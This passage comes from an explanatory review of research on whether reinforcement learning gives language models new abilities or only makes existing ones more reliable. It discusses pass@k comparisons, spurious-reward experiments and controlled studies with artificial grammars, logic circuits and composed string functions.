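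In another experiment with rule 54, some models wrote out 16 intermediate rows instead of jumping to the last one. Above a certain amount of compute, this method suddenly worked better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because these models now had enough compute to apply the rule itself. With less compute, a model had to learn the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when they collide.

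Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end, but no computer could finish the search. The network learns patterns that partly replace that search, such as the values of the pieces. Self-play uses computing power to find these patterns, and the network can then apply them with little computation.

This explanation is convincing, but nobody has yet tested it with measurements of self-play. The evidence about AlphaZero is the size of its network, and Finzi and colleagues warn that counting stored weights can greatly overstate the information in a model. Their chess measurements use games between people. The definition of epiplexity also assumes a fixed source of data, but self-play games change as the player improves. The mathematical guarantee is weak too. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they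 prove that data exists whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length. Logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model learns a useful skill. In the chess experiments, models that saw the final position before the moves extracted more structure than models that saw the moves first. After fine-tuning, they were better at judging which side had the better position, but no better at solving puzzles.

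What the learner already has matters too. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that if a learner is given a simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulator's output can fall sharply, because the learner can use the code instead of looking for patterns. AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start, but finding good moves still took a great deal of computation.

### Derivable skills and contingent facts

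Computing power, however great, lets a learner work out only what its starting information implies. A skill or theorem is derivable if it follows from rules the learner has. A fact is contingent if those rules don't determine it, so the learner must get it from text or an environment. For example, the digits of π are derivable, but physicists had to measure the strength of gravity.

AlphaZero could work out by playing against itself that the Berlin defence is a good reply to the Ruy Lopez. It could not have discovered that people call the reply the Berlin defence, or when anyone first played it, no matter how many games it played.

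Scores are a very inefficient way to learn most contingent facts. A seven-digit serial number, for example, contains about 23 bits. A model that reads the number can learn it from one example. A model that is told only whether each guess is right or wrong needs about 5 million guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. Under GRPO, nearly every group of attempts would contain only failures and so provide no learning signal. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested a small version of this by training models to memorise a random number in 60 runs. As predicted, the number of attempts needed stayed constant when the model was shown the answer, but grew with the size of the problem when it received only a score.

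Questions with few options are an exception. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the score of a random guess carries 0.81 bits of information, so a model could learn a measured constant from a handful of attempts. The fact then comes from the answer key, a document that the developer has and can search. For contingent facts, an answer key is an ordinary source, even if the model never reads it.

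A model can learn facts from its environment that nobody wrote down for it. In the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, the 256-token limit did not follow from the rewriting rules, and the model adapted to it during training only through failed attempts. An agent could similarly learn that a particular test server is slow or that a particular tool rejects long file names. Such facts are recorded in the environment's code and settings.

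Whether a model can work something out or has to be told it also depends on computing power. The factors of a very large number follow from the number itself, but if no feasible calculation can find them, a model has to be told them, just as it has to be told the date of an event. Many practical skills require both deduction and outside information. When fixing a bug, a model can deduce that a loop runs once too often, but it has to read the name of a library function somewhere or find it by running the code.

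## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or reweight old ones?

Reweighting means that training raises the frequency of correct answers the base model already gave occasionally, without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that current training mostly reweights.

### Curves that cross

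Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples, before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion to versions that other researchers had already trained with GRPO. The six tests ranged from the school word problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024. The largest k was usually 128, but 1,024 on the two small competition tests. The base and trained versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples.

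The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. The pattern was much the same in programming and visual reasoning.

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed on four the starting model had solved.

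The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Model | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Early in training, the trained model and its base model are nearly tied at 256 attempts. Models trained with five other algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, three of them slightly above the base model. The trained model fell clearly behind only with further training, which added little to its accuracy on one attempt. Less varied answers explain only part of the gap between trained and base models. When the researchers made a trained model's sampling as random as its base model's, it still solved fewer problems when both had many attempts.

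Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining limits what a language model can discover, a limit AlphaGo Zero didn't have because it had no pretraining. Pretraining keeps most of a language model's attempts close to what it already does, and attempts that stray far from that are usually nonsense and score 0.

### Were the solutions really there?

A base model that solves a problem only after many attempts might have guessed the answer. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The trained model also had 25, and at least one solution was sound for 23. On AIME 2024, the researchers excluded problems that a model could guess without reasoning. They found sound solutions to five of six problems for the base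 model and four of six for the trained model. Guessing was therefore not the main explanation on GSM8K, but six competition problems are too few to say much about harder mathematics.

They also tested whether the base model would find the trained model's solutions surprising. Their measure was perplexity, which for a solution of T tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where x is the problem and yₜ is the token at position t. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the solutions that the base model itself was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

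The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model to each problem. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a single decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million and the rest are routine, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write it.

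### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, using a mathematical Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. This model scored well above its base model at both small and large k, whereas a version trained by RLVR did not. They infer that the distilled model learned new reasoning patterns from the stronger model's solutions.

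Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *The Invisible Leash?*, training the same Qwen model on one dataset with either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on examples. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and reinforcement learning 55.2%. Training could therefore increase the number of problems the model could solve, but reinforcement learning did not do so.

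This contrast matters for records because distillation leaves a dataset that a developer can list and search. But the teacher may have learned its skill by trial and error. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, training a smaller model on the large model's rollouts worked at least as well as long reinforcement learning on the smaller one. A skill can therefore begin in one model without a source document and reach the next through ordinary training text. This also makes the word "base" ambiguous, because several studies of reinforcement learning start from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and what those models could already do includes whatever R1 learned from its own attempts.

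### What reweighting would mean for an inventory

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights old abilities, an inventory of the base model's abilities based on its source documents remains largely useful. The trained model's solutions would be ones the base model could already write because it had learned to from documents. An investigator could look for a skill's origin in the pretraining text without the rollouts. A developer who had filtered a topic out of that text would have less reason to fear that practice on other problems would bring it back.

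Factual recall is the clearest case of reinforcement learning reweighting an old ability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of factual questions. The trained models did much better with up to 64 attempts per question, but by 256 attempts the gap had narrowed on every set. Training had mainly made it easier for the models to recall facts they already stored, so searching the pretraining text would still be the right way to find where those facts came from.

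Skills are harder to trace because a solution that a base model writes once in a thousand attempts may combine pieces from many documents, and a search would then find only the pieces. An inventory also wouldn't show how often the model produces each solution, so it couldn't show which rare solutions training had made common.

### Which pretraining habits win

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, so they could trace such habits to their sources. They used open mathematical text and three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable style. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 have solutions in two different styles of program, while OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions and counted how often each style appeared.

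A model with 150 million parameters started out writing in a mixture of styles, but by the end of its first pass through the questions it wrote almost everything in the TinyGSM style. Accuracy rose most during that switch. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly, perhaps because the model had lost some solutions it could previously write in the other styles.

The final style in this experiment can be traced entirely to the data sources, but a list of those sources would not have predicted which style would win. With one mixture of data, the small model at first wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet training settled on TinyGSM, the more accurate of the two. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, training settled on that style instead and accuracy suffered. A model with 1 billion parameters answered mostly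 in ordinary language after training, although it was given the same data as a small model that settled on TinyGSM.

Reinforcement learning changed more than the style of the models' answers. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, one of the larger models scored 43.6% on the harder MATH-500 test, up from 33.4%. A small model also improved, even though it was pretrained only on TinyGSM and had learned only one style. Models that had seen similar problems in pretraining gained the most on MATH-500, so the improvement still depended on documents. These results are compatible with reinforcement learning reweighting small steps that are useful for many problems, such as correct arithmetic.

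### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a model improves when its score has nothing to do with its answer, the improvement must come from something it already had. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a mathematical Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on several kinds of score. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
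| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: the program awarded points at random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code in its solutions more often, even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python had a similar effect without any training, raising accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama models.

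Random rewards should push each habit up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the net effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can move a probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a 1% probability reaches its ceiling at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can't reach its ceiling because that would be 108%. Clipping therefore restricts increases less for tokens the model already tends to write. Without clipping, runs went up or down by chance.

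Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) proposes two alternatives. The first is that the model had already seen the test. When given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. The second alternative in *Checking the Checkers* is that clipping is too weak to matter and that strong models from several families can gain from meaningless rewards. Leaked test questions would be the most convenient explanation for an inventory, since a search of the pretraining text could find them.

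All three explanations attribute the gain to the starting model. But they concern training with flawed rewards, and training with correct rewards may do more. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse under random rewards. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models. With correct rewards, the Qwen model's use of code rose, then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real.

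### What the model never samples

The limit on rejection sampling and self-play, that training cannot reward a solution the model never produces, is a more general reason to expect reweighting. Wu and colleagues write a common training objective as the average of

R(x, y) − λ · log(π(y|x) / q(y|x))

where R is 1 for a correct solution y and 0 otherwise, q is the base model's probability for that solution, and π is the trained model's. The second term penalises drift from the base model, and λ sets how strongly. For a single question, the best possible π is proportional to q(y|x) · e^(R/λ). Training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor and then rescales.

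With λ = 0.2 the factor is e⁵, or about 148. A base model that is right 1% of the time becomes right about 60% of the time. One that is right once in a billion attempts becomes right about once in seven million, an improvement no user would notice.

Because the limit is practical rather than absolute, Wu and colleagues define access as at least one success within a fixed number of samples. Many developers also drop the penalty, which removes the ceiling on the factor. The model must then still find a success, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of samples that all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore provide no signal.

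The way around this is to start with easier problems, as in STaR's addition experiments. The formula above doesn't include how learning easier problems can help with harder ones, because it treats each question separately.

### ProRL's longer training

ProRL, a training method from NVIDIA, was a direct reply to the case for reweighting. NVIDIA's researchers argued that earlier runs had stopped too soon and had trained mostly on mathematics, for which the base models were already well prepared. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported new patterns of reasoning but also some decline in performance at large k.

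Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, compared its models and several others with their starting models, question by question. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
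| Nemotron-1, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may not solve it in the next batch. But if training had changed nothing, luck would produce about as many gains as losses. The ProRL model stopped solving more than three times as many questions as it started solving.

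The results partly support ProRL's claim about varied tasks, since 39 of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics. An earlier version of the model also beat the starting model on three kinds of puzzle at every number of samples tried. On others, it was only more reliable. It solved 96% of hard graph-colouring puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting legs, it solved 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model went from 4% to 40%.

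Longer training can also undo gains. In a separate run on a small distilled model, Wu and colleagues counted 13 newly solved olympiad questions after 30 steps but only 5 after 300, while the number the model could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61. The run used a simpler method than ProRL, so it does not show that all long training undoes gains.

### Requiring correct reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models guess better than that when the likely answers are small numbers. When k, the number of attempts per problem, is large, an AIME score may partly measure guessing.

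Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

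The trained model did not lead on every test. On two easier tests, the base model could also solve the problems with valid reasoning given enough attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. A separate 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked only some of its verdicts by hand. If its verdicts favor the tidy style of trained models, it may reject valid but messy work from the base model.

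Wen and colleagues also explain how checking only the answer can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, and suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. The average score is pα + (1 − p)β. On average, rollouts with correct reasoning score (1 − p)(α − β) above this, and the others score p(α − β) below it. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the differences are +0.64 and −0.16, so training favours correct reasoning. But the argument holds only if p is above zero at the start. It explains why correct reasoning becomes more common, which reweighting would also achieve.

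*Steepest Paths First* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It studied a model with a thinking mode that users can switch off. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on Wen and colleagues' measure when the comparison was with the untrained model with thinking off. With thinking on, the untrained model came close to the trained one at large k, so most of the apparent new ability was already there before training. The runs lasted only 100 steps, and Wen and colleagues' base model has no such switch, but their result could still partly reflect a base model that rarely uses its most effective approach.

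Programming gives stronger evidence for new ability because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model kept its lead over its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other programming models. Results for a single model can also depend on the test. Skywork-OR1 kept its lead on one version of LiveCodeBench but lost more questions than it gained across Wu and colleagues' wider set of tests.

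### Which k counts as having an ability

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. By Yue and colleagues' standard, a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can already solve it. But a user might have to read thousands of answers and know which one to trust. A program that checks answers makes the search practical, but most everyday questions have no such program. For most users, a model that improved from 12% to 96% on graph colouring would have gained a new ability.

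Reliability also matters more in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a task of 20 consecutive steps in about 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR produces new abilities by improving the model at simple steps until it can combine them. Researchers have since tested this idea in controlled experiments. If it is right, thoroughly reweighting small skills could look like adding a new large one.

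Pass@k cannot settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or reweights old ones, because the answer can change with k. A low score at small k may reflect unreliability rather than inability, a high score at large k may reflect lucky guesses, and no value in between is a natural choice. A developer assessing a dangerous skill might choose a large k because a determined attacker can try many times, while someone choosing a model for work would care about k = 1.

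### Larger models and newer methods

The 2025 experiments were also small. In their own longest run, Yue and colleagues generated about 460,000 rollouts (450 steps with 128 problems and eight attempts at each). Training used 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and more than 100 million for Reflection's Beam. The closest test to a leading model is a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a commercial reasoning model from the French company Mistral. Yue and colleagues' conference slides report that it showed the same pattern. *Ring-Zero* does not settle the matter for larger models either. It describes pretrained knowledge as a boundary that reinforcement learning cannot fundamentally cross, but also credits hard training problems with expanding the model's reasoning boundaries.

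Newer results suggest that the answer depends heavily on the training method. *CurveRL* (2026) changed how much weight training gives to different problems. On base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO again fell below the base model at large k, to varying degrees, while CurveRL stayed above it in nine of ten comparisons, with up to 1,024 attempts. The starting model also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while the same training after fine-tuning on examples only made existing answers more reliable. But 32 attempts are too few to rule out that the starting model could already find the new solutions on rare occasions.

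Tools may make a bigger difference, because a model that can search or run code receives new information during an attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found curves that crossed in the opposite direction. On one category of tasks, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by 4 points at 64. Because the test stopped at 64 attempts, it can't establish the paper's conclusion that the base model couldn't solve the extra problems with any number of attempts.

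*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated. The 2025 findings should still hold for ordinary GRPO on mathematics with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In that setting, training makes a model much more reliable but expands the range of problems it can solve little or not at all, and may shrink it. The findings are a poor guide to what the largest current runs can teach a model, since those runs use far more attempts, more varied tasks and tools. To repeat the comparison on a leading model, researchers would need a copy from before reinforcement learning, which companies that sell access to closed models rarely release.

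## Experiments in which everything the model read is known

More sampling from a base model cannot show where its answers come from if nobody knows everything it was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the pretraining text themselves. Abdulsalam and colleagues did this with the artificial language in which a model learned to rewrite "bae" as "a" in one step. Their study is the closest anyone has come to testing a complete source-based inventory. Other researchers start from an ordinary pretrained model and invent only the task. They know every text that states the task's rules, but not what other training text might have helped the model.

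### A language with 20 letters

The "bae" example uses simplified rules. The grammar used in the experiments has 20 letters and 38 rules, each of which expands a letter into a string of two to six letters. For example, "a" expands to "qs", "q" to "nd" and "s" to "iq". No two rules produce the same string, so a model can also apply them backwards and contract "qs" to "a".

A program writes the pretraining text by starting from a random word and applying between 5 and 50 random rules, one per line. Each line gives the word before the change, the rule and where it was applied, and the word after. In one extract, "bqt" expands to "feqt", then "fendt", then "fendka", and then the "fe" contracts back to "b", which gives "bndka". These random walks have no goal, so the model reads a great many legal moves but no solutions to problems.

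The problems come later, in reinforcement learning. The program picks a target letter, expands it several times, and shows the model only the target and the final word. Starting from "a", it might produce "qs", then "nds", then "ndiq". The model then has to find its way back:

1. Contract "nd" to "q", which turns "ndiq" into "qiq".
2. Contract "iq" to "s", which turns "qiq" into "qs".
3. Contract "qs" to "a".

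Two kinds of shortcut would make this solution shorter. A parallel contraction does independent steps at once, such as going from "ndiq" straight to "qs". A macro contraction merges steps that depend on each other, such as going from "qiq" straight to "a", where the second contraction needs the "s" that the first produces.

The format check requires each line to start from the word that ended the previous one, but it doesn't test steps against the rules of the grammar, so a model could score 1 with a step that no sequence of rules allows. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore audited every line separately, without affecting the score. They could tell single contractions, macros, parallel contractions and invalid steps apart because they knew all the rules.

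### What the model learned from its own attempts

The researchers sorted the problems into five levels by how far a solution in single steps would exceed the 256-token limit. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the problems, all at the three easiest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both of the hardest levels with 16 attempts per problem.

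Those two levels had 32 problems, so the base model had failed on them 32,768 times in a row. If its average success rate had been higher than about 1 in 11,000, a run of failures that long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so for practical purposes it could not solve these problems.

The model first became more reliable at single contractions. Shortcuts (macros and parallel contractions) multiplied only after that, and the model kept reusing them until it had a fairly stable set. Single contractions may have improved first because problems within the token limit reward reliable single steps.

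During training, the program drew each token from the model's five most likely options at that point. Every token in a new shortcut therefore already ranked fairly high, but the model had almost never produced the whole sequence.

### Why it helped to use the failures

The researchers also trained a copy of the base model by rejection sampling, with the same problems and the same number of attempts. It improved early and then levelled off. It explored enough, trying plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. The results differed because the two methods treat failed attempts differently.

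Take a group of G rollouts to one problem, of which n succeed. The mean score is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G. Under GRPO, the algorithm used here, each success then has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has one of −√(n/(G − n)). Now choose any feature that a rollout may have, such as a particular shortcut. If k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures have it, the total push on the feature is

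k⁺ · √((G − n)/n) − k⁻ · √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The bracket is the feature's rate among successes minus its rate among failures. Its sign determines the direction, because the square root on the right is positive whenever the group has both successes and failures.

The experiments used groups of four rollouts. Suppose two rollouts in a group succeed, one containing a valid shortcut and the other an invalid step. Both failures also contain the invalid step, but neither contains the valid shortcut. The valid shortcut gets a push of 2 × (1/2 − 0) = +1, and the invalid step gets 2 × (1/2 − 2/2) = −1. Rejection sampling trains only on the two successes, where each feature appears once, so the training text gives no basis for distinguishing them.

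The derivation leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the base model, and it depends on small groups. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection sampling would move the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning, which fits rejection sampling's good results early in training. It falls behind over many rounds, as the model repeatedly copies a few accepted rollouts, including their errors.

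### The same practice in a different order

The pretraining text contained no shortcuts, but it still determined whether the model would find any. To test this, the researchers varied a weight, ρ, that sets how strongly the text generator favours contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of the contraction is 1/4 with ρ = 1 and 4/7 with ρ = 4. A higher weight puts more contractions in the text and makes runs of them longer.

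Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed shortcuts during reinforcement learning. Models pretrained with higher weights developed them earlier and more often. To find out whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, the researchers built another body of text with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2, but fewer runs of them. The model trained on it behaved much like the one at ρ = 1.

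This result would have been hard to predict from an inventory of the source text. The two bodies of text use the same rules, have roughly the same number of contractions, and contain no examples of shortcuts, yet only one prepared the model well for learning shortcuts. The useful property was how often one contraction followed another, which a reader would probably not have thought to measure before seeing the experiment.

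*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also used artificial problems and fully controlled training text. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new kind of context, but only if pretraining had included a small amount of that context. The model therefore needed some material that made up very little of its pretraining text, and a summary by dataset would easily leave it out.

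### The same test on a pretrained model

Each shortcut in the grammar is a fixed string, so the small model might have memorised those that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar test with circuits of logic gates on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger. An XOR gate outputs "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B XOR B is always false, and A XOR false is A, so A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. A single step removes one gate, and a macro removes several at once.

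Qwen had presumably read about logic gates, so the researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens. They first fine-tuned the model to teach it what each token did and how to remove one gate at a time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, scoring its final answer and setting a limit of 128 tokens.

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose single-step solutions fitted within the limit. It rarely solved circuits whose single-step solutions were longer, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 of 40 that required saving two, 6 of 40 that required saving three and 4 of 40 that required saving four. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and an exact check found no invalid steps.

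The variable names changed with every circuit, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a string. The researchers also counted how often it used each type of macro correctly:

| Macro | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

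In the first three macros, part of the circuit has the same value whatever Y is. The model extended what it had practised to the third macro, which training never required. The fourth, known as the absorption law, works differently. A search of Qwen's pretraining text would almost certainly have found this law, but the model never applied it to the disguised gates.

The circuit test is weaker evidence of where the skill came from than the grammar experiment. Qwen had already been trained on a lot of text about logic, and the fine-tuning showed it only single steps, which may have discouraged an existing habit of combining steps. Reinforcement learning might then have partly restored that habit. The comparison begins after fine-tuning, so it can't rule this out.

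### Learning to combine string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested composition more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". If another function then reverses the result, the answer is "saehit". The model has to predict the final string without running any code.

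The researchers first taught the individual functions to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model solved problems with the function's code in the prompt, and the researchers kept the correct solutions and removed the code from the prompts. Fine-tuning on about 116,000 of these examples taught the model what each function name meant. From then on, its prompts contained only the function names. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group and tested it on combinations from the other.

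They compared three ways of continuing:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection sampling on pairs of functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

The model needed both the pairs and reinforcement learning. With both, it also improved on problems with four functions, from about 1% to 15%, although it had never practised more than two together.

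On problems with one or two functions, the starting model matched the trained model's pass@k when given more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found on mathematics tests. On problems with five functions, however, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. A test that mixed easy and hard problems could hide this growing lead. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this happened in earlier studies, since training on problems a model can already solve gives it little incentive to learn a new skill.

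The training also changed the model's mistakes. On problems with three functions, most of the starting model's answers ignored the fact that there was more than one. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, that error disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes were in working out a single function. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers into these categories.

What the model learned also helped with a different task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. The researchers used reinforcement learning on strings only to train a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown. Its accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. Practice on single string functions raised accuracy only to about 20%, and a model without the Countdown basics failed completely.

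Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama was already a large pretrained model, so reinforcement learning may have amplified a way of composing functions that it had learned in pretraining. Code on the web often has functions inside other functions. The objection is hard to dismiss, especially because the model had just been trained on 116,000 examples with one function each, which could have trained it to treat every problem as having only one. The Countdown result fits either explanation. The functions and their names were new, however, so the solutions themselves were not in the pretraining text.

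In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result on composition. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic modulo 11 with disguised numbers, then gave it problems with three to five parts, each of which needed the answer to an earlier part. If fine-tuning had included examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer problems. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues had their model practise on pairs, while this model went straight from single problems to three or more parts. If it never solved any of those, GRPO had no correct answers to reinforce.

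The same experiments show how much a model can gain by choosing between methods it already has. Some problems were easier to work forwards and others backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture, then applied reinforcement learning to harder problems. The forward model improved only from 57.0% to 58.3%. The backward model went from 24.5% to 50.8% by mastering the problems suited to working backwards. The mixed model went from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it learned within about 40 training steps which method to use on which problem. Neither single-method model invented the method it hadn't seen, so in this case the solutions in the fine-tuning data limited what reinforcement learning achieved.

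### When better single steps are enough

Practice on single functions barely improved Yuan and colleagues' model on longer problems, but *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* reports that such practice can be enough. Its tasks come from Algebrarium, a program that generates problems in invented algebraic systems. In one system, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

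As in any long task, the chances of success at each step multiply. With five independent steps at 30% each, the chance of solving the whole problem is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about 1 in 400.

If training raises each step to 70%, it becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, or about 1 in 6.

The chance of getting one step right has slightly more than doubled, but the model is about 70 times as likely to solve the whole problem.

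The study treats a problem as beyond a model if the model's success rate is below 0.023, and expects a problem with a rate of 0.0024 to produce no successes in 128 attempts. But at 0.0024, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹²⁸, or about 27%, and with 1,024 attempts it is about 92%. At the threshold itself, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is about 95%. The threshold is approximately 3/128, the highest success rate that remains plausible after 128 failures. That many failures can rule out higher rates, but a rate below the threshold doesn't show that a problem is out of the model's reach.

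This affects the main result, in which 22.6% of the problems that the base models failed 128 times had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average success rate on those was about 60%, a large practical gain. But some of these problems probably had a success rate like the one in the worked example before training, and the base models would have solved them in a longer test. The evidence that the base model lacked the ability is much weaker here than for the 32 hardest grammar problems.

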